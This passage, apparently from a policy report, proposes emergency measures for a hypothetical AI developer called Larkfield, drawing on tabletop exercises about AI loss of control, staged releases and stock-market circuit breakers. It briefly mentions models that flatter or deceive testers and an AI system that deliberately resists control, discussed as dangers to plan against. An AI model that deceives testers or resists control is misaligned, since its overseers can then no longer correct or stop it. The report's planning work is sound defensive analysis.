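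Exercises on other dangers produced similar requests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players struggled to tell in time whether they were seeing protest, foreign influence or an attack. Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, draws on 26 games played up to February 2026.

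US agencies have also held exercises but have released less about the results. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two that the federal cybersecurity agency ran with companies and foreign partners to improve how they share information. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the agency held the first at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024 and kept the scenario secret, which is normal practice.

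In January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Fairfax County, Virginia, brought together federal officials and local public safety leaders for a tabletop exercise. The group's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) lists the problems they discussed, from slow responses to long shutdowns of emergency systems.

Another exercise more closely resembled Larkfield's second scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes players working under time pressure with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. Signs of foreign interference then made the evidence harder to interpret.

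The companies rehearse too, but they disclose little about it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planning includes worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Preparing for public anger may be sensible, but it doesn't show that a company can stop a model at any hour.

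These exercises are better at finding gaps than at showing that a plan works. The organisers choose what happens, and players can order a shutdown without anyone having to carry it out. The players may also differ from the people who would decide in a real crisis. Of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials were in the same run. Most of the scenarios open with a crisis already under way, so the exercises provide little evidence of how people would respond to a slow rise.

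Larkfield could test both halves of its plan with drills. For the slow rise, it could give managers nine months of invented readings, one at a time, and see when they act and what reasons they give for waiting. For the jump, it could slip a false score into the nightly results without warning and measure how long the engineer takes to respond, which a discussion around a table can't show.

### Releasing software in stages

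Software companies often give an update to a small share of users first, watch for faults, and then extend it to more. Larkfield could do the same with each new version. Before each release, it could set the fault rate at which it would return everyone to the last accepted version.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without releasing it in stages, and by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't receive the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. If the company had sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. It later promised to release such updates in stages. The accident shows that withdrawing an update quickly may not be enough, although we can't tell from one case how often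 staging prevents harm.

A staged release works best for obvious faults, such as crashes. Testers may like a flattering or deceptive model, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. Misuse is also more dangerous than ordinary faults because a few attackers can do great harm. If 1,000 of a service's users want to misuse a model, a release to a random 1% of all users will reach about ten of them, and one may be enough. Larkfield should therefore choose trustworthy first users and test for misuse before anyone gets access.

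### Halting a falling market

Larkfield's single-step trigger borrows an idea from stock exchanges, which have a ready-made rule for sudden price falls. US exchanges stop trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, according to Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*. The first two halts last 15 minutes, and the third lasts for the rest of the day. Since everyone knows the rule beforehand, nobody has to argue for a halt while prices are falling.

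Critics fear a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before the halt and so push prices towards it. In January 2016, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020). Prices hit both limits on two of the first four days, and China then dropped the system. Many people blamed the narrow gap between the limits.

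The US results from March 2020, when the 7% rule halted trading four times, are more encouraging. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that share prices steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed the rules, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also found that the halts helped overall, although prices swung more just after reopening.

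The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noticed that prices fell faster as they neared the limit, which is consistent with a magnet effect, but said it is hard to know what would have happened without the halts. Four halts in one unusual month are weak evidence either way, though they count against the claim that a fixed trigger always makes a panic worse.

A magnet effect could also occur among AI developers. If Larkfield's staff know that a score of 186.9 will block new versions, they may rush one out at 186. The pace trigger and the test before each release limit the damage, but the company should also watch for releases that cluster just below that threshold.

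The comparison with markets does not extend to ending the halt. A market can reopen after 15 minutes because traders mainly need time to think, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous after a pause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers with a quick reset only for accidental losses of control, such as a runaway interaction among AI agents that stops once someone cuts the link between them. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, the paper recommends escalating step by step and removing the threat before lifting any restriction. Larkfield may not know on the first morning which kind of loss of control it faces, so its conditions for return depend on evidence rather than elapsed time.

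Larkfield also can't stop everyone, as an exchange can when it halts trading. Only a government could halt all the developers in its territory, and a government halt with no end date would carry its own risks. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that officials should need objective, verifiable findings before they use emergency powers over AI, and that the law should limit how long those powers last. Under its proposal, a laboratory's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny.

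Time limits can protect people from a government that keeps emergency powers too long, but they may not match how long a response takes. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. If safeguards took four months to build, legislators would have to extend a declaration five times. Cato's demand for independent scrutiny is easier to meet in a slow rise, when there are months to confirm the evidence. After a jump, the company would have to act on its own alarm first, and the government could use the three-day pause to check that alarm.
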